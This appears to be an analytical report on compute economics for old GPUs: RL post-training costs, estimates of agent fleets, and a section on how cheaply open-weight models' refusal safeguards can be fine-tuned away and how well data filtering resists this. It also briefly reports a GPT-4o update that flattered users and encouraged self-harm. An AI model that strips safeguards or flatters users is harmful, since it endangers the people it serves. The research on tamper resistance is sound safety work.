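A is the advantage. ρ is the probability of the text under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Raising ρ increases the expression when A is positive, and lowering ρ increases it when A is negative. The clip function limits ρ to a range set by ε, so pushing the model further in one step doesn't increase the expression. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for moving.

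An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second model to predict rewards. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory. After the update, the trainer sends the new weights to the inference engine, and the next step begins.

### Why generation takes most of the time

Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as generation, but it can process all the tokens in a finished rollout in parallel, as in prefill. Memory bandwidth usually limits generation, which is mostly decode.

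A step with 512 prompts and 16 rollouts each, averaging 20,000 tokens per rollout, would produce 164 million tokens. At the 1,232 tokens a second that yobo2u got from DeepSeek-V4-Flash on eight A800s, 64 such servers would need about 35 minutes to generate them. Updating all the weights on the same text would take those 512 GPUs about 7 minutes at 20% utilization, and running the reference copy would take about 2 more. Doubling the decode speed would therefore save 17 of the 44 minutes, compared with 6 for tripling the speed of the other two stages.

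Larger batches could shorten generation considerably. Each server has 128 rollouts to write, but yobo2u ran at most 16 requests at once. With speculative decoding, 16 requests already make the chips read about 90% of the experts in each pass, if the tokens are spread evenly. Running all 128 together would therefore require reading few additional experts and mostly use spare arithmetic capacity. If total output tripled, generation would take about 12 minutes. Some of the measured time was also spent processing long prompts, whereas DeepSeek's mathematics questions average only 122 tokens. But FriendliAI reported that speculative decoding accepted fewer guesses on short texts.

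The size of the KV cache determines whether such a batch fits in memory. For 128 rollouts of 20,000 tokens each, V4-Flash needs about 9 GB of cache, while DeepSeek-R1 needs 180 GB. Eight A100s holding R1 at 4 bits would have just enough room for all 128 rollouts with data-parallel attention. If every GPU held a full copy of the cache, they could run only 21 rollouts at a time.

A step also can't finish until its longest rollout does. yobo2u's single-user speed is 217 tokens a second, so a 65,536-token rollout would take five minutes even if the server did nothing else.

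### What DeepSeek-R1 cost, and larger runs since

DeepSeek's best-known run used chips that now count as legacy. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the company's account of the run, published in *Nature* in September. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, then R1 with a mixture of methods, both from the V3 base model.

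| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, 512 H800s for about 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating examples for supervised training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1, 512 H800s for about 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The base model cost an additional $6 million or so, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. That is about 20 times the cost of the later training, and anyone who downloads the base model avoids it.

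R1-Zero's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Each generation phase produced 8,192 rollouts, the same number as in the example above, which DeepSeek split into 16 updates. The 10,400 updates took 650 phases of about 18 minutes each, including training. The same run would have taken 512 A800s about 330 hours if memory bandwidth had limited the speed, or about 630 hours, still less than a month, if 16-bit arithmetic had.

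Developers now train larger models this way. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, started from the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 and updated all its weights. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports a score of 61.3% on Cursor's own coding test, up from 36.0%, though further pre-training on code contributed to the gain. Cursor also removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which turns trivial differences between rollouts into large advantages when all the rollouts in a group are equally correct.

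Applied Compute used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. In *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, Feng and Bertoncini (2026) report that the model completed 50 steps on B300s within a day and matched the performance that a model of about 300 billion parameters had taken several days to reach. Each checkpoint was 28 TB and would take 75 to 90 minutes to save at the speeds they saw on shared file systems. They made saving two to four times faster by bypassing the operating system's file cache, which should also work on older servers.

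Generating tokens would be the main obstacle to repeating this on old chips. Hyperstack got 14 tokens a second from Kimi K3 on 32 H100s, and generating 164 million tokens at that rate would take 135 days. An owner would need either a smaller model or many more simultaneous rollouts and a faster network.

### Rollouts on scattered machines

The machines that generate rollouts can be far apart because they don't need to communicate with one another. They receive weights from the trainer and return text. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes the first large run of this kind, which trained a 32-billion-parameter model on a worldwide network that anyone with suitable hardware could join.

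Sending the weights is the hard part. DeepSeek-V3's BF16 weights would take three hours to send over a 1-gigabit connection. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this by sending only the weights that changed. In its tests, about 1% of the weights changed at each step, because the learning rate was so low that most updates disappeared when the trainer rounded its 32-bit weights to BF16. That fraction is plausible because BF16 values near 0.02 are 0.00012 apart, so an update of 0.000001 should change roughly one weight in 120 after rounding.

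The team ran updates on two to six H100s in the United States and rollouts on four to twelve A100s in Canada, over a link of 0.5 to 1 gigabit a second. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the trainer sent 202 MB per step instead of 15.6 GB. Five steps took 5 minutes 9 seconds, compared with 15 minutes 48 seconds when it sent the full 15.6 GB each time. Throughput was within 9% of what the team calculated for a single well-connected data centre. In another test, spreading four A100s across Canada, Japan, the Netherlands and Iceland reduced throughput by only 14%.

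For this work, one H100 was equivalent to about two A100s. Ruan and colleagues report 1.21 to 1.59 times as many tokens per dollar as a reserved H100 cluster. The higher figure is generous. The job needed the equivalent of 12 H100s, but the comparison charged for 16 because providers rent such clusters in blocks of eight.

The largest model in these tests had 14 billion parameters. If DeepSeek-V3's changes shrank in the same proportion, each step would require sending about 17 GB, which would take a little over two minutes at 1 gigabit a second. Cursor's experience suggests this is realistic. Its changes to a trillion-parameter model came to a few gigabytes per step, and it distributed them through ordinary cloud storage to inference clusters in the United States and Europe.

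Someone with a dozen separate A100 servers could therefore use all of them for one training run. Each site would need enough memory for a full copy of the model, and computing the updates would still require a proper cluster.

### Stale rollouts and mismatched precision

If the trainer waits for every rollout, most of the machines sit idle while the slowest rollouts finish. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) identifies this problem in training agents, whose longest tasks take far longer than the rest. Its system keeps generating rollouts while the trainer updates the weights. Because short rollouts finish first, the system also collects a stock of rollouts before the first update so that the trainer doesn't learn mainly from short ones.

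Asynchronous training produces stale rollouts, meaning rollouts generated by an earlier version of the model. A little staleness seems harmless, but more lowers quality. Ruan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 800 steps with different limits on staleness. With a limit of one step, it scored 72.8% on AIME 2024 with 16 attempts per problem. The score fell to 67.4% with a limit of two steps and 63.0% with a limit of four. Their system gives no work to machines more than one version behind. Cursor's inference engines instead load new weights mid-rollout, so later tokens come from a newer version of the model.

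Even with a fresh rollout, rounding and different kernels can make the trainer and the inference engine calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text, so ρ may not start at exactly 1 as it should. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can also send a token to another expert. Cursor's engine therefore records which experts it used for each token, and the trainer uses the same ones. For V4-Flash, which uses 6 experts in each of 43 layers, the record would take about 258 bytes per token, or 42 GB for the example above. A single 1-gigabit link would transfer that in under six minutes.

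Four-bit rollouts don't necessarily make the mismatch worse. Feng and Bertoncini found that Kimi K3 with a BF16 trainer had about the same mismatch whether the inference engine used BF16 or 4-bit expert weights. They suggest that K3 is unusually tolerant because only 47% of the parameters it uses for each token are in low precision. The figure is about 97% for GLM-5.2 and 5.3.

A100s may have an advantage here because they usually keep activations at 16 bits. *EpiLoRA* (2026) found that a 9-billion-parameter model trained with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations needed no correction for the mismatch. It was as accurate as a corrected run with 8-bit weights and activations. The uncorrected run took 4.2 GPU-hours on an H100, compared with 3.1 for the corrected run, but 16-bit activations slow an A100 less because it has no FP8 circuits. One set-up ended 3.4 points below a BF16 run, so an owner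 would still have to check the results.

### Reinforcement learning with LoRA

*Miles v0.1* (2026) explains that LoRA reduces the memory the trainer needs for optimizer data, and that the trainer has to send only the small adapter after each update. The review *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) reports that LoRA performs about as well as full-parameter training in reinforcement learning, even at very low ranks.

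One explanation is that rewards contain little information. R1-Zero's training used 5.3 million rollouts, and a right-or-wrong grade carries at most one bit, so all the grades would fit in less than a megabyte, which is well within the capacity of a small adapter.

Mind Lab's training of Kimi K2 is the most relevant run for old hardware. The lab used LoRA and reinforcement learning to train the 1.04-trillion-parameter model on 64 H800s, according to BestHub's *How Mind Lab Trained a Trillion‑Parameter Agentic Memory*. Full-parameter training with Adam would need at least 208 such chips to hold the weights, gradients and optimizer data. BestHub's headline claims the run used 10% of the usual hardware, which implies a full-parameter cluster of 640 GPUs, far above that minimum. *MinT* (Cao, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a service Mind Lab has since built for training and running many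 adapters.

LMSYS reports a reinforcement learning run on Kimi K3 with 64 GB300s. The same GPUs alternated between generating with 4-bit weights and training in BF16. After 60 steps over 12 hours, the model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, up from 13. The test cut answers off at 4,096 tokens and counted unfinished ones as wrong, so some of the gain may come from shorter answers rather than better mathematics. The whole run used at most 16 million tokens, a tenth of what one step uses in the example above. At start-up, the trainer used enough memory to fill about 133 A100s.

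A framework called Orbit needs far less hardware. xyzlabs reports in *Orbit Claims Single-Node RL Post-Training for Trillion-Parameter AI Models* that Orbit trains trillion-parameter models on eight B200s. Eighteen A100s have the same total memory, but they would need different kernels and a fast network between servers.

| Run | Model size | Weights trained | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 671B | All | 512 H800s |
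| Composer 2 | 1.04T | All | B200 generation, in several regions |
| Applied Compute, Kimi K3 | 2.8T | All | B300s |
| Mind Lab, Kimi K2 | 1.04T | LoRA | 64 H800s |
| LMSYS, Kimi K3 | 2.8T | LoRA | 64 GB300s |
| *EpiLoRA* | 27B | LoRA | One 48 GB L40S |

### Tasks, graders and skill

Guo and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning depends on hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power. A large cluster of old GPUs provides only the computing power.

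DeepSeek used about 26,000 mathematics problems, 25,000 coding tasks, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. It left out mathematical proofs because they were hard to check. Many programming problems came without usable tests, so DeepSeek had a model write candidate tests and kept the ones that correct programs passed and faulty programs failed.

Training with a poor grader can make a model worse. When DeepSeek used a model to judge how helpful answers were, the rewards kept rising while the trained model's performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used such judgements only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage.

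Agents also need somewhere to act. Cursor runs each coding task in its own virtual machine, on a platform that can manage hundreds of thousands of them per cluster. These machines run on ordinary processors, which export controls on AI chips don't restrict. Moonshot has released the sandbox software it used to run its agents, according to research notes on *Kimi K3*, and *INTELLECT-2* published its tasks and graders. Public material helps most with subjects that many people already train on, such as mathematics and coding. For an unusual goal, the owner has to write the tasks and build the grader.

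Skill is harder to obtain than software. Feng and Bertoncini found that their inference engine combined two sets of weights at start-up and kept using the old result after every update, which silently corrupted the rollouts. At Cursor, a faster but less exact form of division made training collapse after about a hundred steps. Mind Lab had unusual expertise. In *Optimizing Reinforcement Learning at Trillion-Parameter Scale*, Jiang (2026) lists himself as a maintainer of veRL, a widely used program for this kind of training, and a contributor to two other programs in the same system.

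AI may ease this shortage too. Moonshot reports in its announcement of *Kimi K3* that an early version of the model did most of the team's kernel optimization late in its development.

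## How little computing it takes to undo safeguards

Undoing a model's safeguards takes roughly a thousandth or less of the 147,000 H800-hours DeepSeek used to turn V3 into R1-Zero and R1, so a limit on new chips would do almost nothing to prevent it. Some safeguards take no computing to avoid because they are not part of the downloaded files.

### Safeguards that stay with the host

A company that runs a model on its own machines can filter prompts and answers, watch for misuse, ban accounts and withdraw a faulty version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a GPT-4o update that OpenAI reversed in April 2025 after outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million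 times a month.

None of these controls applies to a model on private hardware. A developer can publish a filter along with the weights, but the hardware's owner decides whether to run it. Such filters still help by preventing accidents and deterring unskilled users, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models.

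In government tests, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute compared Kimi K3 with closed American models. To measure what the closed models could do, the testers ran them without their system-level safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot switch off. Anyone who runs K3 on their own machines starts without such safeguards.

The owner does get the behaviour the developer trained into the weights, mainly a tendency to refuse dangerous requests. That tendency varies widely between models. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 open and closed models on biology requests they should decline, and the models' results spanned more than 90 percentage points.

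Some strong open models refuse little in cybersecurity, so their owners may have no safeguards to remove for these tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) described that model's safeguards and security as mixed, and found that the safeguards allowed the model to help develop exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws). According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such work either.

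### The cost in A100-hours

Researchers have published ways to remove a model's trained refusals using a tiny fraction of the computing it took to train the model. A generous estimate for this further training is 300 million tokens. Willison (2026) reports in *Inkling* that Thinking Machines trained its open model Inkling on 45 trillion tokens, 150,000 times as many.

Training a model with 37 billion active parameters on 300 million tokens takes 6.7 × 10^19 operations, by the usual formula of six operations per active parameter per token. An A100 at 40% utilization would need about 150 hours. The table also shows a much less efficient run.

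| Model | Active parameters | A100-hours at 40% | A100-hours at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13B | 50 | 210 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37B | 150 | 590 |
| Inkling | 41B | 160 | 660 |
| Kimi K3 | 104B | 420 | 1,700 |

Even at 10%, eight A100s would finish the DeepSeek-V3 job in about three days. Updating every weight would require at least 135 A100s for their memory, but LoRA should fit on one server, and the chips in either set-up can be six years old.

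Computing would limit attackers only if a defence were far stronger than any known one. In a month, 256 A100s at 20% utilization could train a model of DeepSeek-V3's size on about 180 billion tokens, 600 times the allowance above. Only one group has to do this work. Tse and colleagues point out that once a skilled team publishes an altered model, people with few resources can download and run it.

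Safeguards can also weaken by accident. The framework cites research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data made models less safe, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents should then retest the model's refusals.

### Willingness and knowledge

A model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. In that case, further training only has to remove the refusal. If the model lacks knowledge of the subject, training has to supply it, which takes suitable data as well as computing and may not succeed.

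OpenAI studied both possibilities before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company simulated an attacker with strong technical skills and a GPU budget of at least a million dollars. At $2 an hour, a million dollars buys 500,000 GPU-hours, over 3,000 times the 150 hours calculated above. The researchers made a version of gpt-oss-120b that almost never refused and kept its general ability. They then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

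In biology, the model's scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because it had stopped refusing. It still scored lower than OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own tests, and it led on that one by one point. On outside tests by SecureBio, it was about level with o3.

Training the model not to refuse could add almost nothing in cybersecurity, since the original model had never refused the test questions. The extra training raised its score on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every model OpenAI tested scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as poor use of time, and a short period of specialised training did not fix these weaknesses.

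The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded the altered model did not reach the company's "High" level of risk in either field. In biology, a model at that level would give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and that a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model.

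The result is weak evidence about today's models. Kimi K3, released a year later, completed a simulated network attack in the government tests. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026. Someone who wants to misuse an open model with abilities like these only has to restore its willingness to help.

### Worst-case tests since gpt-oss

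Casper and colleagues wrote in a paper published in March 2026 that they knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a fine-tuning test before release. Thinking Machines has since reported one in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which describes versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small that the company trained to comply with harmful requests. The company found that these versions gave no new help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compared with other open models. Four outside organisations also tested the models before release and reached similar conclusions.

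Both companies mainly asked how much risk a release would add to what people could already download. This is a sensible question about a single model, but if each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release passes while the total risk keeps rising. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves and recommend judging absolute risk as well.

Z.ai took a different precaution with GLM-5.3. It first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access and opened its API, and published the weights last. Tse and colleagues say worst-case fine-tuning tests are necessary before an open release, but their framework includes no results from such a test of GLM-5.3.

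Staged release gives defenders time to prepare and lets a developer stop at any stage before the last. Thinking Machines suggests offering fine-tuning on the developer's own servers as an intermediate stage, because the developer can monitor customers and cut them off. Thinking Machines sells such a service, so it has a commercial interest in the idea.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

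Developers have also tried to make the weights themselves harder to alter, mostly with methods that change a finished model. The inventors of these methods often report that a model withstands thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but when other researchers test them, even the best ones withstand only several hundred, according to Casper and colleagues.

Filtering dangerous material out of the pre-training data has worked better, since the model then has no hidden knowledge to recover. The main evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents about biology that could help make weapons. The stricter filter removed 8 to 9% of documents. A more selective filter used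 a second program to check suspicious documents and took less than 1% of the computing used for training. Neither filter lowered scores in unrelated subjects.

The team then trained the models on the kind of text it had removed. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with earlier defences. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two H200s, and O'Brien and colleagues write that this much training "is not a very large amount" in absolute terms.

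They expect good training data to be a bigger obstacle than computing. The harmless material they used as a stand-in cost more than $200,000 to make, including its tests. Dangerous material would probably take more expertise to assemble, though nobody has measured how much an attacker would need.

The defence has a serious gap, because when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models could use it about as well as unfiltered ones. A second defence, added after pre-training, reduced this problem, but no combination of defences held up when the team both supplied the passage and fine-tuned the model. An agent with a search tool could therefore make up for some of what the filter removed. It may still search less well than a model that knows the field, just as human novices search less well than experts, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test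 of this in large models.

Filtering training data also works better against some dangers than others. It can remove specialised facts, which come from a small share of documents, but it has not reliably stopped models from being abusive or complying with harmful requests. Hacking is difficult to filter for because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

### What later studies found

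Two follow-ups in 2026 support filtering, though on small models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as weak in medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

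Undoing this filter took 13 times as many tokens as undoing a leading method of "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. In the same test, filtering whole documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did in *Deep Ignorance*, was only 1.5 times as durable as unlearning. *Deep Ignorance* found a more than tenfold advantage, but the two studies used different subjects and measures of recovery, so a single multiplier for filtering would be misleading.

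*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) extended the idea to models that process protein sequences. Removing viral proteins from the training data made models of up to 3 billion parameters worse at handling those proteins but not others. The effect was again greater in larger models. The paper nevertheless calls robust protection of open-weight models an unsolved problem.

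In a third study, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) found that the measured advantage of the *Deep Ignorance* models could disappear under a different test. They argue that missing information alone does not guarantee slow recovery. An attacker might therefore need fewer than the 300 million tokens reported from one experiment.

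### Whether leading open models use it

No developer of a leading open model appears to have published evidence that its training-data filtering withstands determined fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford write that most leading AI companies do some basic filtering. For gpt-oss, OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. The remaining text was probably more than enough to learn from.

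Thinking Machines calls filtering an active research question and doesn't say it used the method to protect Inkling. Willison found almost nothing of interest in the model's training-data documentation. Tse and colleagues describe filtering as one of the most durable defences, but don't say whether Z.ai used it on its own models.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists data curation among the ways to make open models safer. A government relying on data curation would have to persuade developers before they began pre-training. Most of them would need to take part, because an attacker can choose any capable model that still has the knowledge others filtered out. Filtering the training data of future models also does not change DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K3 and the other models that people have already saved.

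One proposed defence, hardware locking, would probably prevent a model from running on older chips such as A100s and V100s, because it would encrypt the model so that it ran only on approved, secure machines. Nobody has demonstrated it for a frontier model, and Casper and colleagues doubt that it would be practical outside niche uses. A locked model would also no longer be open-weight in the usual sense, since its users could not run it independently.

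## How many agents a fleet of old GPUs could run

An agent session is one running copy of a model's working context, carrying out a task over many steps with tools. The number of sessions a fleet can run at once is roughly:

sessions = working GPUs × share available × tokens per second per GPU / tokens per second per session

The share available is the part of the GPUs' time that the owner can give to this work rather than to training, paying customers or maintenance. Memory sets a separate limit for each group of GPUs that holds one copy of the model:

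sessions per group ≤ memory left for the KV cache / cache per session

The number of sessions a fleet can run depends on how fast each one needs to be, because each session slows down as a GPU serves more of them. Finn ran 2,048 short requests at once through DeepSeek-V4-Flash on four GH200s, and each got fewer than 3 tokens a second. At 512 sessions per GPU, as in that test, 100,000 GPUs would run 51 million sessions. If every eight A800s served one user at yobo2u's 217 tokens a second, 100,000 GPUs would run 12,500.

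### Waiting for tools and reusing input

An agent stops writing while it waits for a tool, such as a program that tests its code. The server can work for other agents in the meantime:

sessions in progress = sessions writing at once × (writing time + waiting time) / writing time

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and chips, has a hardware benchmark called AgentPerf that replays recorded sessions of coding agents. *AA-AgentPerf* gives a median output of about 150 tokens per turn. *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* gives tool delays of under 0.1 to 5 seconds, with a median of about one second.

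When 16 users shared V4-Flash on eight A800s, each got about 77 tokens a second. A 150-token turn takes about two seconds at that speed, so a one-second wait allows 50% more sessions. Each of four users got only 3.5 tokens a second from Kimi K3 on 32 H100s, so the same turn takes 43 seconds and the wait allows only 2% more sessions. The true gain is probably smaller in both cases, because a few turns are far longer than the median.

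Real tools can also take much longer than five seconds. If every turn ended with a one-minute test run, the eight A800s could keep about 500 sessions in progress instead of 16. The idle sessions' caches would still take up memory. If each cache held 27,000 tokens, the average input in AgentPerf, 500 caches would take about 48 GB on every GPU, nearly all the memory left after loading V4-Flash.

Reusing cached input matters even more. At 1,232 output tokens a second, the eight A800s would finish about eight 150-token turns a second. If they reprocessed 27,000 input tokens for each turn, they would have to process about 220,000 input tokens a second. At 65% of their advertised arithmetic speed, they could process only about 62,000, even if they generated no output. Reusing 89.7% of the input, as in Umans' replay, would cut the load to 23,000 tokens a second, a little over a third of that limit.

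Cached input is also priced lower. GMI Cloud, which rents out GPUs, lists Kimi K3's input at $3.00 per million tokens, or $0.30 if it is already in the cache.

yobo2u's speeds probably depended on reuse as well. FriendliAI's copy of the results gives an average of 0.296 seconds before the first token for a single user, with prompts that averaged about 43,000 tokens. Processing those prompts in full would have required about 145,000 tokens a second, but eight A800s cannot exceed 96,000 even at their full advertised speed. The results are therefore a reasonable guide for agents that keep returning to the same context, and too optimistic for agents that read new documents all the time.

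### How many old chips Nvidia has sold

Nvidia doesn't publish sales by chip. Epoch AI estimates them by splitting the company's AI computing revenue among its products, then dividing each product's share by its average price. The table adds up Epoch AI's quarterly figures.

| Chip | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to October | Total | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 702,000 | 193,000 | – | – | 0.90 million | 0.69–1.16 million |
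| A800 | 28,000 | 93,000 | – | – | 0.12 million | 0.09–0.16 million |
| H100 and H200 | 39,000 | 889,000 | 2,672,000 | 707,000 | 4.31 million | 3.64–5.09 million |
| H800 | – | 116,000 | – | – | 0.12 million | 0.09–0.14 million |
| H20 | – | – | 963,000 | 533,000 | 1.50 million | 1.18–1.89 million |

The total is about 6.9 million chips. The ranges are sums of each quarter's 5th and 95th percentiles, so they are probably somewhat too wide. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million H100s and H200s outside China, which is close to the 4.3 million from Epoch AI's model.

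The A100 figure undercounts the total because Nvidia first shipped the chip in June 2020, but the data begin in early 2022. The data also leave out V100s and anything sold after October 2025.

By arithmetic speed, the chips in the table equal about 5 million H100s. The B200s and B300s Nvidia had sold by October 2025 equalled about 6.4 million, and the gap has surely grown since.

Counting H20s by arithmetic speed understates their value for running agents. The 1.5 million H20s equal only 224,000 H100s in arithmetic speed, but about 1.8 million in memory bandwidth. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes running that 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 16 H20s for quick responses or on 32 for high total output.

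### Who owns them

Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle own about 60% of all Nvidia computing power, counting both new and old chips. If they owned the same share of A100s, H100s and H200s, other owners would have about 2 million of those chips.

Other large owners include CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, which had about 520,000 GPUs at the end of 2025. It had bought nearly half of them in 2023 and 2024, when it was buying mainly H100s and H200s. xAI's two data centres near Memphis had the computing power of about 550,000 H100s, and Tesla reported the equivalent of 120,000 H100s for training. Dozens of smaller cloud companies probably own most of the rest.

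Chinese customers legally bought nearly all of the 1.7 million A800s, H800s and H20s. They also bought 10 to 20% of Nvidia's A100s before the October 2022 export controls, which would be 59,000 to 118,000 of the A100s sold in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that all these chips together have the arithmetic speed of about 400,000 H100s.

Smuggled chips may exceed that. Epoch AI estimates that 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached mainland China illegally in 2024 and 2025. The number of physical chips could be much lower, because one B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s. Grunewald and Fist earlier estimated that more than 100,000 A100s and H100s were shipped to China in 2024.

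Individual cases suggest that large shipments are possible. In 2026, US prosecutors accused several employees of the server maker Supermicro of illegally shipping Nvidia servers worth at least $500 million, and possibly $2.5 billion. Another allegation concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose data centres held tens of thousands fewer chips than it had ordered. Epoch AI assumes that none of the chips Nvidia credited to its largest customers ended up in China, so its estimate would be too low if some did.

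Nvidia's sales already include smuggled chips, so smuggling doesn't add to the world's stock. It does change who can use the chips and how easily a government can find them.

### How many still work

Epoch AI expects AI chips to last three to six years and doesn't subtract retired ones from its totals. If 5% of A100s and A800s stopped working each year, about 81% would be left after four years. At 10%, about 66% would be left. Both rates are assumptions. They would leave 670,000 to 830,000 working chips of the roughly one million in the table.

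Chips that cloud companies retire may still work, and second-hand buyers can put them back into use. So far the companies have had little reason to retire older chips. Epoch AI assumed CoreWeave would retire no capacity in 2026 because demand for older GPUs was still strong.

A fleet loses more sessions to failures when the model needs many GPUs. If 5% of GPUs were broken at random and nobody moved the working ones, only 66% of eight-GPU servers and 19% of 32-GPU groups would have every GPU working. Even with 1% broken, 28% of the 32-GPU groups would have at least one broken GPU. An owner can combine the good parts of several damaged servers, but this takes labour and spare parts.

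### Two cases for 100,000 GPUs

If an owner used 100,000 working A800s only to run DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the fleet could run 12,500 copies, since each copy needs eight GPUs. With 16 sessions per copy, the fleet could run 200,000 sessions at about 77 tokens a second.

Kimi K3 needs 32 H100s in Hyperstack's set-up, so the fleet could run 3,125 copies. At four sessions per copy, the fleet would run 12,500 sessions at 3.5 tokens a second. At the server's limit of 49 requests per copy, it would run 153,000 sessions, but each session would have too little cache space for most agents.

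An AgentPerf result for DeepSeek-V4-Pro falls between these cases in speed. Nvidia reports that an H200 can support 1.4 agents at 30 tokens a second each, so 100,000 H200s would support 140,000 agents. An H100 would probably support fewer, since it has 80 GB of memory and an H200 has 141 GB.

The next table repeats the calculation for longer contexts.

| Model and group of GPUs | Context in tokens | Sessions per group | Sessions on 100,000 GPUs | Tokens a second each |
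|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, eight A800s | 1,000–128,000 | 16 | 200,000 | 77 |
| V4-Flash, eight A800s | 1,048,576 | 13 | 160,000 | not tested |
| V4-Pro, eight H200s | 27,000 on average | 11 | 140,000 | 30 |
| Kimi K3, 32 H100s | short prompts | 4 | 12,500 | 3.5 |
| Kimi K3, 32 H100s | 131,072 | 1 | 3,125 | up to 5.8 |
| Kimi K3, 32 H100s | 1,048,576 | 0 | 0 | – |

V4-Flash loses few sessions because its cache is small. Even if every A800 held a full copy of the cache, 13 sessions of a million tokens would fit. The speed of 77 tokens a second is an average over all the prompt lengths yobo2u tested. Speculative decoding partly makes up for the extra work of long contexts, because each pass through the model produces more tokens when prompts are longer. According to FriendliAI, each pass produced about 3 tokens with 1,000-token prompts and 5.1 with 128,000-token prompts.

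If Hyperstack's 32 GPUs had split Kimi K3's cache instead of each storing a full copy, they would have had room for 4.5 million tokens, or 34 sessions of 131,072 tokens each. That would raise the whole fleet's memory limit to about 106,000 sessions, but the sessions would be very slow unless the owner also improved the network.

Based on these measured systems, 100,000 old GPUs could run about 3,000 to 200,000 sessions with contexts of about 128,000 tokens. Most of the gap comes from the choice of model and the network it needs. The fleet would produce 15.4 million tokens a second with V4-Flash and 44,000 with K3, a 350-fold difference. Tool waits could multiply the number of sessions by 1 to about 30, depending on the task.

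The other inputs matter much less. If 80% of the GPUs worked and the owner could use them 80% of the time, the number of sessions would fall by 36%. The sales estimates are uncertain by about a quarter in either direction. Better data on the stock of old chips would therefore narrow the range only a little, and much less than better tests of large models on those chips would.

V4-Flash also doesn't need a large cluster, because each eight-GPU server works independently. The 670,000 to 830,000 A100s and A800s that may still work could run 1.3 to 1.7 million sessions, even if thousands of owners each had a few servers. K3 could run only on the GPUs that are in groups of 32 or more.

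### What the newest chips could produce

In a similar estimate for new chips, Epoch AI calculated that the world's GB200s and GB300s could produce 500 million to 20 billion output tokens a second if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with about a trillion parameters. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million of these GPUs, which made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power.

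| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | All GB200s and GB300s, tokens a second | Per GPU |
|---|---|---|
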